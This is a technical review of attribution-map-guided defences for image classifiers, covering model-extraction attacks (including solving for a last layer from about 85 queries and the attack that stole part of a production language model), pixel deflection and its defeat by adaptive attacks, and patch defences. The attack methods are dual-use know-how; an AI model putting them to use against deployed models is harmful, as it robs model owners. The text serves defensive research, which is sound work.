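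4. It runs the classifier on the altered image x′ and returns the resulting probabilities.

The attacker knows x but receives the classifier's output for x′. This defense requires extra computation on every query, because the service must compute gradients for the map before running the classifier again on the altered image.

Guiga and Roscoe chose the threshold by trying several values with VGG19 on five photographs, including the elephant and the coffee mug discussed earlier. The table gives the results for all five.

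| Photograph | Pixels changed at t = 0.25 | Probability of the label before noise | Average probability at t = 0.25 | Labels unchanged at t = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 1,038 | 99.48% | 98.92% | 100% |
| Coffee mug | 1,815 | 89.09% | 59.79% | 0% |
| Monarch butterfly | 1,905 | 99.75% | 95.44% | 100% |
| Dalmatian | 1,198 | 99.80% | 80.22% | 0% |
| Egyptian cat | 1,326 | 42.29% | 58.66% | 0% |

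All five labels stayed the same in every trial at 0.25, but three changed in every trial at 0.4. The researchers chose 0.25 because it kept all the labels, so the same five photographs cannot independently test that choice.

The probabilities changed even for images that kept their labels. The mug and the dalmatian would fail the stricter standard, which requires a classifier to keep 90% of its original confidence. The cat's probability rose by 16 percentage points, which is harmless to the user but suggests that the classifier doesn't ignore the noised pixels.

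For the dalmatian, Guiga and Roscoe report 2,623 changed pixels at a threshold of 0.4 and 2,222 at 0.42. Raising the threshold on a single map cannot reduce the number of changed pixels, so one of these counts must also be wrong or come from a different map.

### Which pixels the rule selects

The rule selected between 2% and 4% of the 50,176 pixels in a VGG19 input. It takes every value from zero up to a quarter of the maximum, so it should have selected a large part of the picture. Most values in a typical Guided Grad-CAM map are close to zero, because each is the product of a Guided Backpropagation value and a Grad-CAM value.

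The likely explanation is in the code. Guiga and Roscoe say they slightly modified a public implementation by Gildenblat. In *grad-cam.py*, which appears to be a copy of that implementation, the last step prepares the map for display. It subtracts the map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by 0.1, adds 0.5 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. A pixel with an average score ends up at 0.5, or mid-grey, and pixels with strongly negative scores end up near 0.

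If the rule worked on these display values, and the highest value was 1, then the threshold t selects pixels whose score lies more than (0.5 − t)/0.1 standard deviations below the average. For the elephant, this gives:

| Threshold t | Selected scores, relative to the average | Pixels selected | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | more than 2.5 standard deviations below | 1,038 | 2.1% |
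| 0.3 | more than 2 below | 1,515 | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | more than 1 below | 4,109 | 8.2% |
| 0.42 | more than 0.8 below | 5,820 | 11.6% |

The small counts fit this reading well, as does Guiga and Roscoe's remark that pixels close to half the maximum value are where the background should be. That is true of the display values, but in the original map the background would be near zero. They do not state whether they kept the display step, so the evidence that they did is indirect, but the counts are difficult to explain otherwise.

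Pixels with strongly negative scores can be important. Guided Backpropagation blocks negative signals at every ReLU, but the last step back to the pixels multiplies by filter weights of both signs, so the map contains both large positive and large negative values. These tend to occur side by side, for example on the two sides of an edge. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests, the pixels with the lowest signed scores were almost as informative as those with the highest. The defence therefore probably added noise to some of the most prominent pixels in the map.

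The labels may have survived because the noise touched so few pixels. Guiga and Roscoe also tried pixels near half the maximum, and about 97% of the predictions were then wrong. Pixels near the average make up most of a map, so this test probably changed many more pixels than the others did. It also raised nearly all of them by around 125, so their small effects could add up. The result shows that those pixels could not be ignored as a group under that noise, but it is weak evidence of how much each one matters or of whether the classifier relies heavily on the background.

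A fair comparison of the two groups would change the same number of pixels in each. For the elephant, one could add the same noise to the 1,038 pixels with the most negative scores, the 1,038 with scores closest to zero, and 1,038 chosen at random. If the map is useful, noise in the pixels with scores closest to zero should do the least damage.

The map is also a doubtful choice. It stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, so at least part of the stability under adversarial changes that Guiga and Roscoe cite as a strength comes from the map's insensitivity to the network. In *grad-cam.py*, the Guided Backpropagation half of the map is identical for every class, because it starts from the strongest response at each position in the last convolutional layer rather than from a class score.

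### Twenty pixels against the whole image

Guiga and Roscoe tested LeNet on the first 2,000 images of the CIFAR-10 training set, using noise with a mean of 0.8 (about 38% of the maximum pixel value) and a standard deviation of 0.1. The rule selected an average of 2% of the pixels, or about 20 of the 1,024 in each image, and the label matched the original 82% of the time. When they added noise to the whole image instead, the label matched about 79.8% of the time.

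Changing 20 pixels altered 18% of the labels, and changing all 1,024 altered 20%. If the classifier ignored the 20 pixels, nearly every label should have stayed the same. The gap of 2.2 percentage points between the two results may also be partly chance, since two separate samples of 2,000 images would typically differ by about 1.2 points through random variation alone. Using the same images in both tests would make the comparison more precise, but we would need the results for each image to tell by how much.

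However, the two kinds of noise are not equally disruptive. Adding roughly 0.8 to every pixel mostly brightens the picture and leaves its edges in place, while adding it to 20 separate pixels creates 20 bright dots with sharp edges. The first layer of a trained CNN responds mainly to edges, so 20 dots might change many labels wherever they are placed. A test with 20 random pixels would show whether the map helped, but Guiga and Roscoe do not report one.

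They attribute the lost labels to LeNet's low accuracy of 62% and to the poorer quality of Guided Grad-CAM on shallow networks. The first reason is plausible, because a weak classifier often gives two classes nearly equal scores, and a small disturbance can then change which is higher. But this would be true whichever pixels were changed, so it doesn't support the claim that these pixels are unimportant.

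They also tested a LeNet with a batch normalisation layer, which rescales values to a standard mean and spread. For this network they swapped the two noise settings, using a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The rule selected about 1.8% of the pixels, and 89.5% of the labels stayed the same. Because both the network and the noise changed, it is unclear which caused the improvement.

### The attack with the defence switched on

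Guiga and Roscoe then ran the extraction attack on both LeNets. The attacker sent 4,250 random images to the plain network and 5,100 to the one with batch normalisation, then trained a new last layer for 10,000 passes over each network's outputs. Guiga and Roscoe measured how often the copy and the original gave the same label on CIFAR-10's test images, the copy's accuracy, and the distance between the copied and original weights.

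| | Agreement with the original | Accuracy of the copy | Distance between weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, no noise | 77.36% | 58.15% | 5.90 |
| LeNet, noise | 33.86% | 30.34% | 24.25 |
| LeNet with batch normalisation, no noise | 71.3% | 51.02% | 5.74 |
| LeNet with batch normalisation, noise | 56.9% | 45.29% | 12.89 |

The original networks had accuracies of 64.6% and 62.7%. The noise made the copy nearly useless on the plain LeNet, but with batch normalisation it lowered the copy's accuracy by only about 6 percentage points. The version of the defence that disturbed honest users less also protected the weights less, which is expected if the noise protects them mainly by making the answers wrong.

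With the plain LeNet, the defended service gave honest users the original network's label only 82% of the time. An attacker who queried the undefended network and trained the copy for longer got 85% agreement on test images. The two figures come from different image sets, but the defense would leave honest users with answers about as unfaithful to the original network as those of a stolen copy.

Guiga and Roscoe acknowledge that the random queries may explain the result. For a real photograph, the network usually gives one class a clearly higher probability than the rest. It may give every class a low probability for a random image, so a slight change to the pixels can change the prediction. The noise then disrupts an attacker who sends random images much more than an honest user. But an attacker could send ordinary photographs instead, and the noise would affect those as little as it affects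 other users' photographs.

They also claim that their noise disrupts the extracted weights more than rounding the returned probabilities would, a countermeasure that Tramèr and colleagues had discussed. They publish no experiment with rounding to support this claim.

### Recovering the last layer from 85 answers

The more serious problem is that the attack was weak even without the defence. Someone who knows all the earlier layers can work out the last layer's weights with a short calculation, so they do not need to train a copy of it.

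Let h be the 84 numbers that enter the last layer for a given image. The attacker can compute h exactly. The score of class i is w_i · h + b_i, and the sum in the softmax formula cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\ln P_i - \ln P_1 = (w_i - w_1)\cdot h + (b_i - b_1)$$

The attacker sees the left side and knows h. For each class other than the first, there are 85 unknowns: 84 differences between weights and one difference between biases. Each query provides one linear equation for each of these nine classes. After 85 queries, the attacker can solve all nine systems if the 85 lists of numbers h, each extended by a 1 for the bias, are linearly independent. The attacker can check this before sending any queries. The attacker can't recover the weights of a hidden unit that stays at zero on all the chosen images, so at least one image should activate each unit.

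A network with a single hidden number h and two classes illustrates the procedure. Suppose one query gives h = 1 and probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, and another gives h = 2 and probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047. The natural logarithms of the ratios of the first probability to the second are 1 and 3. The first class's weight is therefore 2 more than the second's, and its bias is 1 less. The weights could be 2 and 0, or 7 and 5, since adding the same number to both doesn't change the probabilities.

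In LeNet's last layer, the calculation determines 765 differences between weights but leaves a common shift of 85 numbers undetermined. Every choice of shift produces the same classifier, so the choice doesn't matter to the attacker. However, this means a copy that behaves exactly like the original can have weights at any distance from the original's, so the reported distances of 5.90 and 24.25 are hard to interpret without correcting for the shift.

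Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, demonstrated this calculation on text classifiers. Each classifier was a publicly available network, BERT, followed by one private layer. When the owner had left the public part unchanged, the copies agreed with the originals on 100% of inputs. This took at most twice as many queries as the private layer had inputs, or 1,536 queries for the larger version of BERT. In theory, one more query than the layer has inputs is enough, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so the researchers collected extra answers and used least squares to find the weights that best fitted all of them.

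When the owner had also adjusted the public part, the attacker could compute h only approximately, and agreement fell, though Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues still reached 82% for some models and tasks. This result is a useful guide to the LeNet defence, which also leaves the attacker with a slightly wrong h, because the attacker computes h for x but the answer is for x′.

In the LeNet tests, the attacker sent 4,250 queries, 50 times as many as the calculation needs, but got only 77% agreement even without noise. The training procedure caused the shortfall, as increasing the number of passes from 10,000 to 30,000 with the same number of queries raised agreement to 85%. Sending more queries did not help, and 5,100 queries with 30,000 passes gave 81%. When only the last layer is unknown, fitting it is equivalent to fitting a softmax regression, for which Tramèr and colleagues had already achieved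 perfect copies with about one query per parameter.

The calculation depends on precise probabilities. If the service rounded 0.953 and 0.047 to 0.95 and 0.05, the logarithm of the ratio would be 2.94 instead of 3. A class whose probability rounds to zero gives no usable equation. An owner who cannot keep the earlier layers secret may therefore gain more from rounding the probabilities than the experiments on this defence suggest. Rounding would also need to be tested against an attacker who collects many answers.

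### What repeated queries remove

Because the service draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can send the same image many times and average the answers. How much averaging helps the attacker depends on the two noise settings.

Let r(x) be the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and let r_j be its derivative at pixel value j. If the noise is small enough for the linear approximation to hold, the average over k repeated queries is about

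$$r(x) \;+\; \mu\sum_{j\in S} r_j \;+\; \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\sum_{j\in S} r_j^2}\; z$$

where S is the set of selected pixels and z is a random number with a standard deviation of 1. The last term comes from the noise's variance, and it shrinks as k grows. The middle term comes from its mean and stays the same however often the attacker repeats the query.

Suppose the service changes 20 pixel values and each has a derivative of 0.05. The table shows the size of each term for the two noise settings in the LeNet tests.

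| Noise | Constant shift | Random error, one query | Random error, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.8, σ = 0.1 (plain LeNet) | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| μ = 0.1, σ = 0.8 (with batch normalisation) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.018 |

On the plain LeNet, nearly all of the noise's effect is a constant shift, so averaging removes almost none of it. With batch normalisation, most of the error is random, and averaging over 100 repetitions removes nine tenths of the random part. If the derivatives have different signs, the shifts partly cancel, which weakens the protection most on the plain LeNet. The linear approximation is only rough in a real network, so averaging would also leave some error from the network's curvature.

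The owner could stop simple averaging by computing the noise from the image, so that the same image always gets the same noise. But the attacker could then get new noise by changing the image slightly each time.

A constant shift protects the weights only if the attacker cannot calculate it. An adaptive attacker knows μ and the selection rule, and can run the earlier layers on any altered image. If the attacker also knew which pixels the service had selected, they could add 0.8 to those pixels, compute h for that image instead of x, and solve the equations as before. The selection depends on the Guided Grad-CAM map, and only part of that map depends on the unknown layer. If the service uses a map like the one in *grad-cam.py*, the attacker can compute the Guided Backpropagation half exactly. For the Grad-CAM half, the attacker could start from a rough estimate of the last layer, predict the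 selected pixels, correct h, solve again and repeat.

The attacker can also choose queries that the noise hardly affects. To find them, the attacker adds noise to various sets of pixels in a candidate image, runs the earlier layers, and keeps the image only if h barely changes. The service's answers to these images will be nearly correct whichever pixels it selects for noise. This is a simple version of the crafted queries that Guiga and Roscoe left to future work. Experiments would be needed to show whether enough suitable images exist for LeNet and whether the repeated correction would settle on the right weights. No other group seems to have published a test of the defence, so the 2020 experiments remain the main evidence for it.

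### Extraction without knowing the earlier layers

Attackers have since come to need less prior knowledge. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) dates the current line of research to a paper that Carlini and two co-authors presented at the Crypto conference in 2020. Carlini's team treated extraction as a code-breaking problem, and their attack recovers fully connected ReLU networks with any number of hidden layers, without knowing any of the weights in advance.

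The attack looks for inputs at which the value entering some ReLU is exactly zero. The network's output has a kink there, which the attacker can detect by comparing three answers:

$$F(x+\delta) + F(x-\delta) - 2F(x)$$

The quantity F(x + δ) + F(x − δ) − 2F(x) is zero where F is linear and generally nonzero at a kink. For F(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and δ = 0.1, it is 1.2 + 0.8 − 2 = 0 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, where the ReLU switches on, it is 0.2 + 0 − 0 = 0.2. The attacker repeats this with changes in different directions to find the weights of the unit that causes the kink, up to a constant factor. The attacker then finds the sign in a separate step and moves on to the next layer.

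Liu and colleagues describe how researchers extended the method to CNNs with pooling layers, then show how to use it without knowing the architecture. A unit in a convolutional layer receives input only from a small patch, so the weights that the attacker recovers for it are zero everywhere else. From the size and spacing of the nonzero patches, the attacker can work out the size of the filters and how far they move at each step. Similar patterns give the number of filters and the type of pooling. In their experiments, this recovered the architecture of every tested network exactly, with only a few extra queries. Guiga and Roscoe had described knowledge of the architecture as an assumption in the attacker's favour, but attackers may no longer need that knowledge.

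Withholding the probabilities also protects a network less than it used to. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents an attack that uses only the predicted label and can in theory produce an equivalent copy of the network. The attack took several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters, which is more than LeNet has. The experiments included networks trained on CIFAR-10. Attacks of this kind use inputs on the boundary between two labels instead of comparing probabilities.

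Researchers disagree about how well label-only extraction scales. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claims that the effort grows only polynomially with the network's size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) objects that some ReLUs are active for almost every input. The attack requires an input that turns such a unit off, and finding one becomes exponentially harder as depth increases. Even one such unit can halt the attack, and ignoring it causes a noticeable error in the copy. Later work on the label-only case includes *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

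Random noise on the input could hinder these attacks more than it hinders the last-layer calculation, because the test for a kink relies on tiny differences between answers to almost identical images. Suppose the noise changes each answer by about 0.022, as in the example for the plain LeNet, and the attacker needs to see a difference of one millionth. The attacker would then have to repeat each query roughly 500 million times and average the answers. Larger steps would make the differences easier to see, but in a deep network a large step may cross several kinks at once. Nobody appears to have tested this by running these attacks against the defence.

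If the noise does help in this way, it helps because it is random, and random noise on any pixels would have the same effect. The attribution map only reduces the accuracy that honest users lose. On the plain LeNet, their accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher with the map than with noise on the whole image.

### A production model's last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) attacked the last layer of commercial language models without knowing the earlier layers. The last layer computes a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, often tens of thousands, from a much shorter list of h hidden numbers. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only h independent directions, however many prompts the attacker sends. The attacker can count these directions to find h and use them to recover the layer's weights.

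The commercial services returned only the probabilities of the top few candidates, but they let users raise the scores of chosen ones. By raising a few candidates at a time, Carlini and colleagues recovered scores for the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the last layers of two models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, and OpenAI confirmed both. They estimated that extracting the last layer of one version of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $2,000, but did not extract it.

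Without the earlier layers, the attacker cannot tell which combination of hidden numbers each weight belongs to. The attacker can therefore recover the matrix only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix, a much larger ambiguity than the common shift in the LeNet calculation. The method also requires more output scores than hidden numbers. LeNet has ten outputs and 84 hidden numbers, so an attacker who did not know its earlier layers could not extract its last layer this way.

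OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. Carlini and colleagues list possible defences, including removing the option to raise scores, refusing to combine it with returned probabilities, and limiting how often a user may apply it to one prompt. Services could also try to detect suspicious patterns of queries, though researchers have often defeated earlier detection systems. Detection may also fail against attacks like that of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, which worked with small numbers of ordinary sentences that nobody could distinguish from normal use.

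Adding enough noise to the scores would also stop the attack, but it could make the model less useful. LeNet had the same trade-off, but here the noise goes directly on the output and no attribution map is needed. The owner can therefore control exactly how much each answer changes, whereas noise on the pixels passes through the whole network and may change one image's label but not another's.

Carlini and colleagues also describe a way to add noise where the model barely uses it. The owner adds extra hidden numbers to the last layer, fills them with random values on every query, and gives them weights too small to change the predictions much. An attacker who counts independent directions then gets the wrong total. In their example, a version of GPT-2 with 768 hidden numbers appears to have 1,024. Because the owner chooses the weights on the noise, the owner doesn't need a map to find inputs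 that the network ignores. But the noise hides only the layer's size and shape from an attacker who works from the outputs alone, and the network still uses its real weights on every query.

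## Altering background pixels to undo adversarial perturbations

Defenders have also altered low-attribution pixels to counter adversarial examples. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) altered a few pixels of every image, mostly in the background, before passing it to the classifier. In their tests, this restored the correct labels of most attacked images and rarely changed those of clean images. The attribution map contributed little to this result, and in the same year an attack designed to defeat the defence reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

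### Why the background

Many attacks change pixels all over an image, regardless of where the object is, but a classifier responds most strongly to the region that contains the object. Classifiers also cope well with ordinary noise. Prakash and colleagues found that replacing 1% of the pixels with nearby ones usually didn't change the label of a clean image. They concluded that altering the background should disrupt the attacker's changes more than it disrupts the evidence for the correct label.

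An earlier defence blacked out everything outside the object. It required someone to supply the object's position for each image, and it reduced accuracy on classes that a network recognises partly by their surroundings, such as airplanes against the sky. Pixel deflection instead estimates the object's position from CAMs and changes only a small random sample of pixels.

The defence needs background pixels that contribute much to the attack but provide little of the evidence for the correct label. If the classifier ignored the background completely, the attacker's changes there would have no effect, and undoing them would not help. Pixels can meet both conditions because a classifier that is unaffected by random changes to them may still be affected by changes an attacker chooses.

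### The robust activation map

A CAM shows the evidence for one class, but a defender facing an attack doesn't know which class is correct. If an attacker has made the network label an elephant "mug", the CAM for "mug" may give the elephant a low score. The defence would then alter the elephant's pixels and leave the background unchanged.

Prakash and colleagues noticed that an attack which changes the top class tends to leave the other likely classes in place. In 38% of cases, the wrong label had been the classifier's second choice for the clean image, and the correct class often stayed in the top five after the attack. They therefore averaged the CAMs of the five most probable classes, halving the weight at each rank:

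$$\widehat{M}(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{M_{c_i}(x,y)}{2^i}$$

Here c₁ is the most probable class and c₅ the fifth. Dividing the result by its highest value gives the robust activation map.

Suppose a pixel on the elephant scores 0.2 in the map for "mug", 1.0 in the map for "African elephant", which is now in second place, and 0.8 in the maps for three similar animals. The weighted sum is 0.525. If the highest value in the summed map is 0.7, the pixel's final score is 0.75, so the defence will usually leave it unchanged.

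The wrong class still supplies about 52% of the total weight, so averaging reduces its influence but does not remove it. Averaging also helps only while the correct class, or one that resembles it, remains in the top five. An attacker who knows about the map could try to push those classes out.

### Deflecting and smoothing

The defence then works as follows:

1. It picks a pixel uniformly at random and looks up its score v in the robust activation map.
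2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If v is lower than this number, it replaces the pixel with a copy of another one, chosen at random from a small square window around it.
3. It repeats these two steps 100 times.
4. It removes noise from the whole image with a wavelet transform and passes the result to the classifier.

A chosen pixel with a score of v is therefore replaced with probability 1 − v, which is 90% for a score of 0.1 and 10% for a score of 0.9. This avoids the hard threshold that Guiga and Roscoe needed. Copying a random neighbour gave an accuracy of 87.5% across six attacks, compared with 72.3% for inserting the neighbourhood's average colour.

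The wavelet transform rewrites the image as a sum of small wave-like patterns, each with its own position, size and orientation. Noise tends to produce many small coefficients, and real shapes produce fewer, larger ones. Soft thresholding shrinks every coefficient c towards zero by a threshold T:

$$Q(c) = \mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(0,\,|c| - T)$$

A threshold of T = 0.5 reduces a coefficient of 3 to 2.5 and sets one of −0.2 to 0. The threshold is roughly σ²/σₓ, where σ is a fixed noise setting and σₓ measures the spread of the coefficients in one group of patterns. Groups with a strong signal have a larger spread, so their threshold is lower and they lose less. Reversing the transform gives the smoothed image.

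### Results and the map's share of them

Prakash and colleagues tested the defense with ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The results include only the 76% that the network labeled correctly. The researchers chose the settings on 300 other images and kept them the same for every attack. By majority vote over ten runs, 98.9% of the clean images kept their correct label, or about 75% of the original 1,000.

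The table gives the accuracy on attacked images for four of their six attacks, again by majority vote.

| Attack | Method | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step that moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount | 20.0% | 81.5% |
| IGSM | Many small FGSM steps | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepFool | Smallest change that crosses an estimated boundary between classes | 26.3% | 90.3% |
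| Carlini-Wagner | Search for a small change that puts a wrong class score on top | 4.8% | 98.0% |

To separate the contributions of the components, they measured the fraction of fooled images that got their correct label back.

| Version of the defence | FGSM | IGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection without the map | 0.735 | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.931 |
| Deflection with the map | 0.746 | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.952 |
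| Deflection with the map and wavelets | 0.769 | 0.927 | 0.948 | 0.981 |

On about 760 test images, using the map recovers roughly 7 more images under FGSM, 15 more under Carlini-Wagner and 2 fewer under DeepFool. The largest gain is for IGSM, but the fractions for IGSM and DeepFool are higher than the accuracies in the first table imply, so these two columns are less reliable. The comparison covers only attacked images, and the map might do more to protect clean ones.

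An independent test found that class activation maps (CAMs) did not improve pixel deflection on small images. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses using a Distribution Classifier* (2019) ran the defense on CIFAR-10 with and without CAMs. Accuracy under FGSM was 36.40% with the maps and 36.35% without, and under IGSM it was 51.59% with and 51.66% without. Accuracy on clean images didn't change either. The paper suggests that CAMs may help more on ImageNet, where images contain many more background pixels.

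Pixel deflection changes too few pixels to literally undo an attack. FGSM alters nearly the whole image, while 100 deflections change at most 0.2% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. Even 10 deflections gave 75.7% accuracy under FGSM in a single run, compared with 79.7% for 100. The defence more likely works because the attacks left images only just across the boundary between two classes, where a slight disturbance could move them back. The Carlini-Wagner results fit this explanation, since that attack is designed to make the smallest change that works, and wavelet smoothing without any deflection already brought accuracy to 95.4%. If this explanation is right, the choice of pixels matters little, and an attacker can defeat the defence by pushing the image further across the boundary.

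### An attacker who knows about the defence

Prakash and colleagues called their attackers white-box because the attackers knew the classifier's weights. But they did not know about the deflection step and created their images for the undefended network. The defence was also supposed to be difficult to attack directly, because replacing pixels at random is not differentiable, so an attacker can't run ordinary backpropagation through it.

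Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around this with an existing technique known as BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Let g be the defence's processing, F the classifier and L the error the attacker wants to increase. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but on the way back treats the replacement step as if it had left the image unchanged. If we apply this shortcut to the whole of g, the gradient is

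$$\nabla_x L\big(F(g(x))\big) \approx \nabla_z L\big(F(z)\big)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The approximation is good because deflection leaves almost every pixel unchanged. The attacker uses this gradient in projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that increase the error. After each step, PGD brings the image back within a fixed distance of the original.

Athalye and Carlini allowed each colour value to change by at most 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, a tighter limit than in the original tests. The defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. When they chose the wrong label in advance, the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Because the defence is random, they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen label in 9 out of 10 runs.

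A short inequality shows why the original tests could not have revealed this. An unaware attacker finds the change δ* that most increases the error of F alone. An adaptive attacker looks for the change that most increases the error of the classifier and the defence together:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(F(g(x+\delta))\big) \;\ge\; L\big(F(g(x+\delta^*))\big)$$

The left side is the maximum error over all permitted changes, and the right side is the error from one of them. Accuracy against an unaware attacker is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against an ideal adaptive attacker, which could be much lower. For pixel deflection under the Carlini-Wagner attack, this upper limit was 98%.

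Real attackers may not know which defence is in place, but Athalye and Carlini argue that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence and try to get around it. They originally defined the unaware attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences failed even against that.

An adaptive attack can also miss a defence's weakness, because it may be the wrong attack or contain a mistake. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, criticises earlier work that tested an improved defence only against the attack that had broken its predecessor. *CLIPure* (2025), which cleans an image's internal representation instead of its pixels, reports that a software setting in its own evaluation had dropped part of the gradient, which hid the defence's weakness to adaptive attacks. The paper notes that a black-box attack might have exposed the error,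 since an attacker who knows less should not do better.

### Masking the highest-scoring regions

Other defences, designed for adversarial patches, use the pixels with the highest attribution scores. These patches are small visible areas, such as stickers, in which an attacker can change the pixels as much as they like. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, observed that a patch produces a dense cluster of high scores, while the important pixels in ordinary photographs are more scattered.

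His defence computes a Guided Backpropagation map for the predicted label and keeps the pixels above a threshold. It then fills small gaps between them, discards clusters below a minimum area and blacks out the remaining clusters in the image. For VGG-19 and targeted patches that covered 2% of the image, this restored the correct label in 98.0% of cases. With patches covering a quarter of the image, it succeeded in only 15.3%. The defence also misclassified 12% of clean images, which lowered the network's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%. This is a much larger loss of accuracy than Prakash and colleagues reported, as one would expect from removing the most influential pixels.

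Hayes then tested an adaptive attacker, who changed the same number of pixels but spread them out so they no longer formed a cluster. The attacker had to estimate the defence's thresholds.

| Area over which the attacker spread the pixels | Correct labels restored |
|---|---|
| 2% of the image | 98.0% |
| 5% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 29.9% |
| Whole image | 4.6% |

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot change pixels across the whole scene, but may still evade the defence by keeping the sticker's scores low. *IAP* (2025) presents patches that are hard to see. For about 70% of them, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch. With access to the model's parameters, the attack got past six patch defences, including Hayes's.

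### Map-guided defences since 2025

In *Explainability-Driven Defense*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) used Grad-CAM to choose which regions of the training images to alter. They blacked out or blurred regions with low scores, then retrained a small CNN on the altered images. In a third version, they suppressed regions that the small network's map highlighted but a ResNet-50's map did not. They tested the retrained networks against FGSM and PGD attacks, and report that blurring gave the largest improvement against PGD.

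On CIFAR-10, blurring raised accuracy under the strongest PGD attack from 0% to 9.89%, but random guessing would score 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was around 1%, which is again chance. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also stayed between 9.3% and 10.5% as the permitted change grew tenfold, whereas a robust classifier's accuracy should fall as the attack gets stronger. A network that gave every image the same label would produce these numbers. The third version did no better, scoring zero against all but the weakest PGD attack.

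Only some recent patch defences have been tested against an adaptive attacker. *SpaNN* (2025), which was, applies many thresholds to a saliency map and detects patches from how the resulting clusters behave, so it doesn't depend on a single cutoff. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) masks the pixels behind the most influential concepts, which are visual patterns extracted from the network's features. The paper claims better results than PatchCleanser, a leading patch defence, but leaves adaptive attacks to future work and acknowledges that a patch might manipulate the concepts themselves.

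*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) applies the same approach to robots. Its defence compares the camera image with the robot's own measurements of its position. If the two don't match, the defence uses a SmoothGrad map to find the image regions that contribute most to the mismatch. It excludes the area where the robot should appear, because the robot's body also scores highly, and masks the most suspicious of the remaining regions. The paper targets transferable attacks, which an attacker builds on one model and uses on another. These are easier to resist than attacks built around the defence.

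Results from object detection suggest the difference matters. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences. The defences that held up better used complex or random models, or relied on properties that all patches share. PAD remained robust, while SAC was easy to bypass.

Defenders can also counter a patch without locating it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes PatchGuard++, which uses a CNN whose feature-map cells each depend on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a few of them. The defence masks every possible patch location in turn and compares the predictions. Defenders can prove that this method will detect certain patches, and it has no attribution map for an attacker to mislead.

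### What robust classifiers rely on in 2026

Most robust image classifiers now come from adversarial training, which puts the attack into the training process. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, describes the standard version as a problem with two nested steps:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

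For each training image x with correct label y, PGD searches for the change δ, within the limit ε, that most increases the classifier's error. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the changed image. This method needs no attribution map and has no separate processing step for an attacker to work around.

Researchers compare these networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models in *VanillaBench*. The best ImageNet model correctly labeled 78.80% of clean images and 62.12% of attacked ones with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the same limit at which pixel deflection's accuracy fell to 0%. The best CIFAR-10 model correctly labeled 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones with a limit of 8/255.

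This robustness reduces accuracy on clean images far more than pixel deflection appeared to. On ImageNet, adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, and the most robust model was 12.2 points behind the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Researchers still rely on such models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, uses four classifiers trained with PGD and 17 more from RobustBench.

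Randomised smoothing is the other main approach in *Auto-ART*. It classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise on every pixel, and returns the most common label. Pixel deflection similarly takes a vote over ten runs, but randomised smoothing has a proof that, except with a small probability of error, no change below a certain total size can alter the answer.

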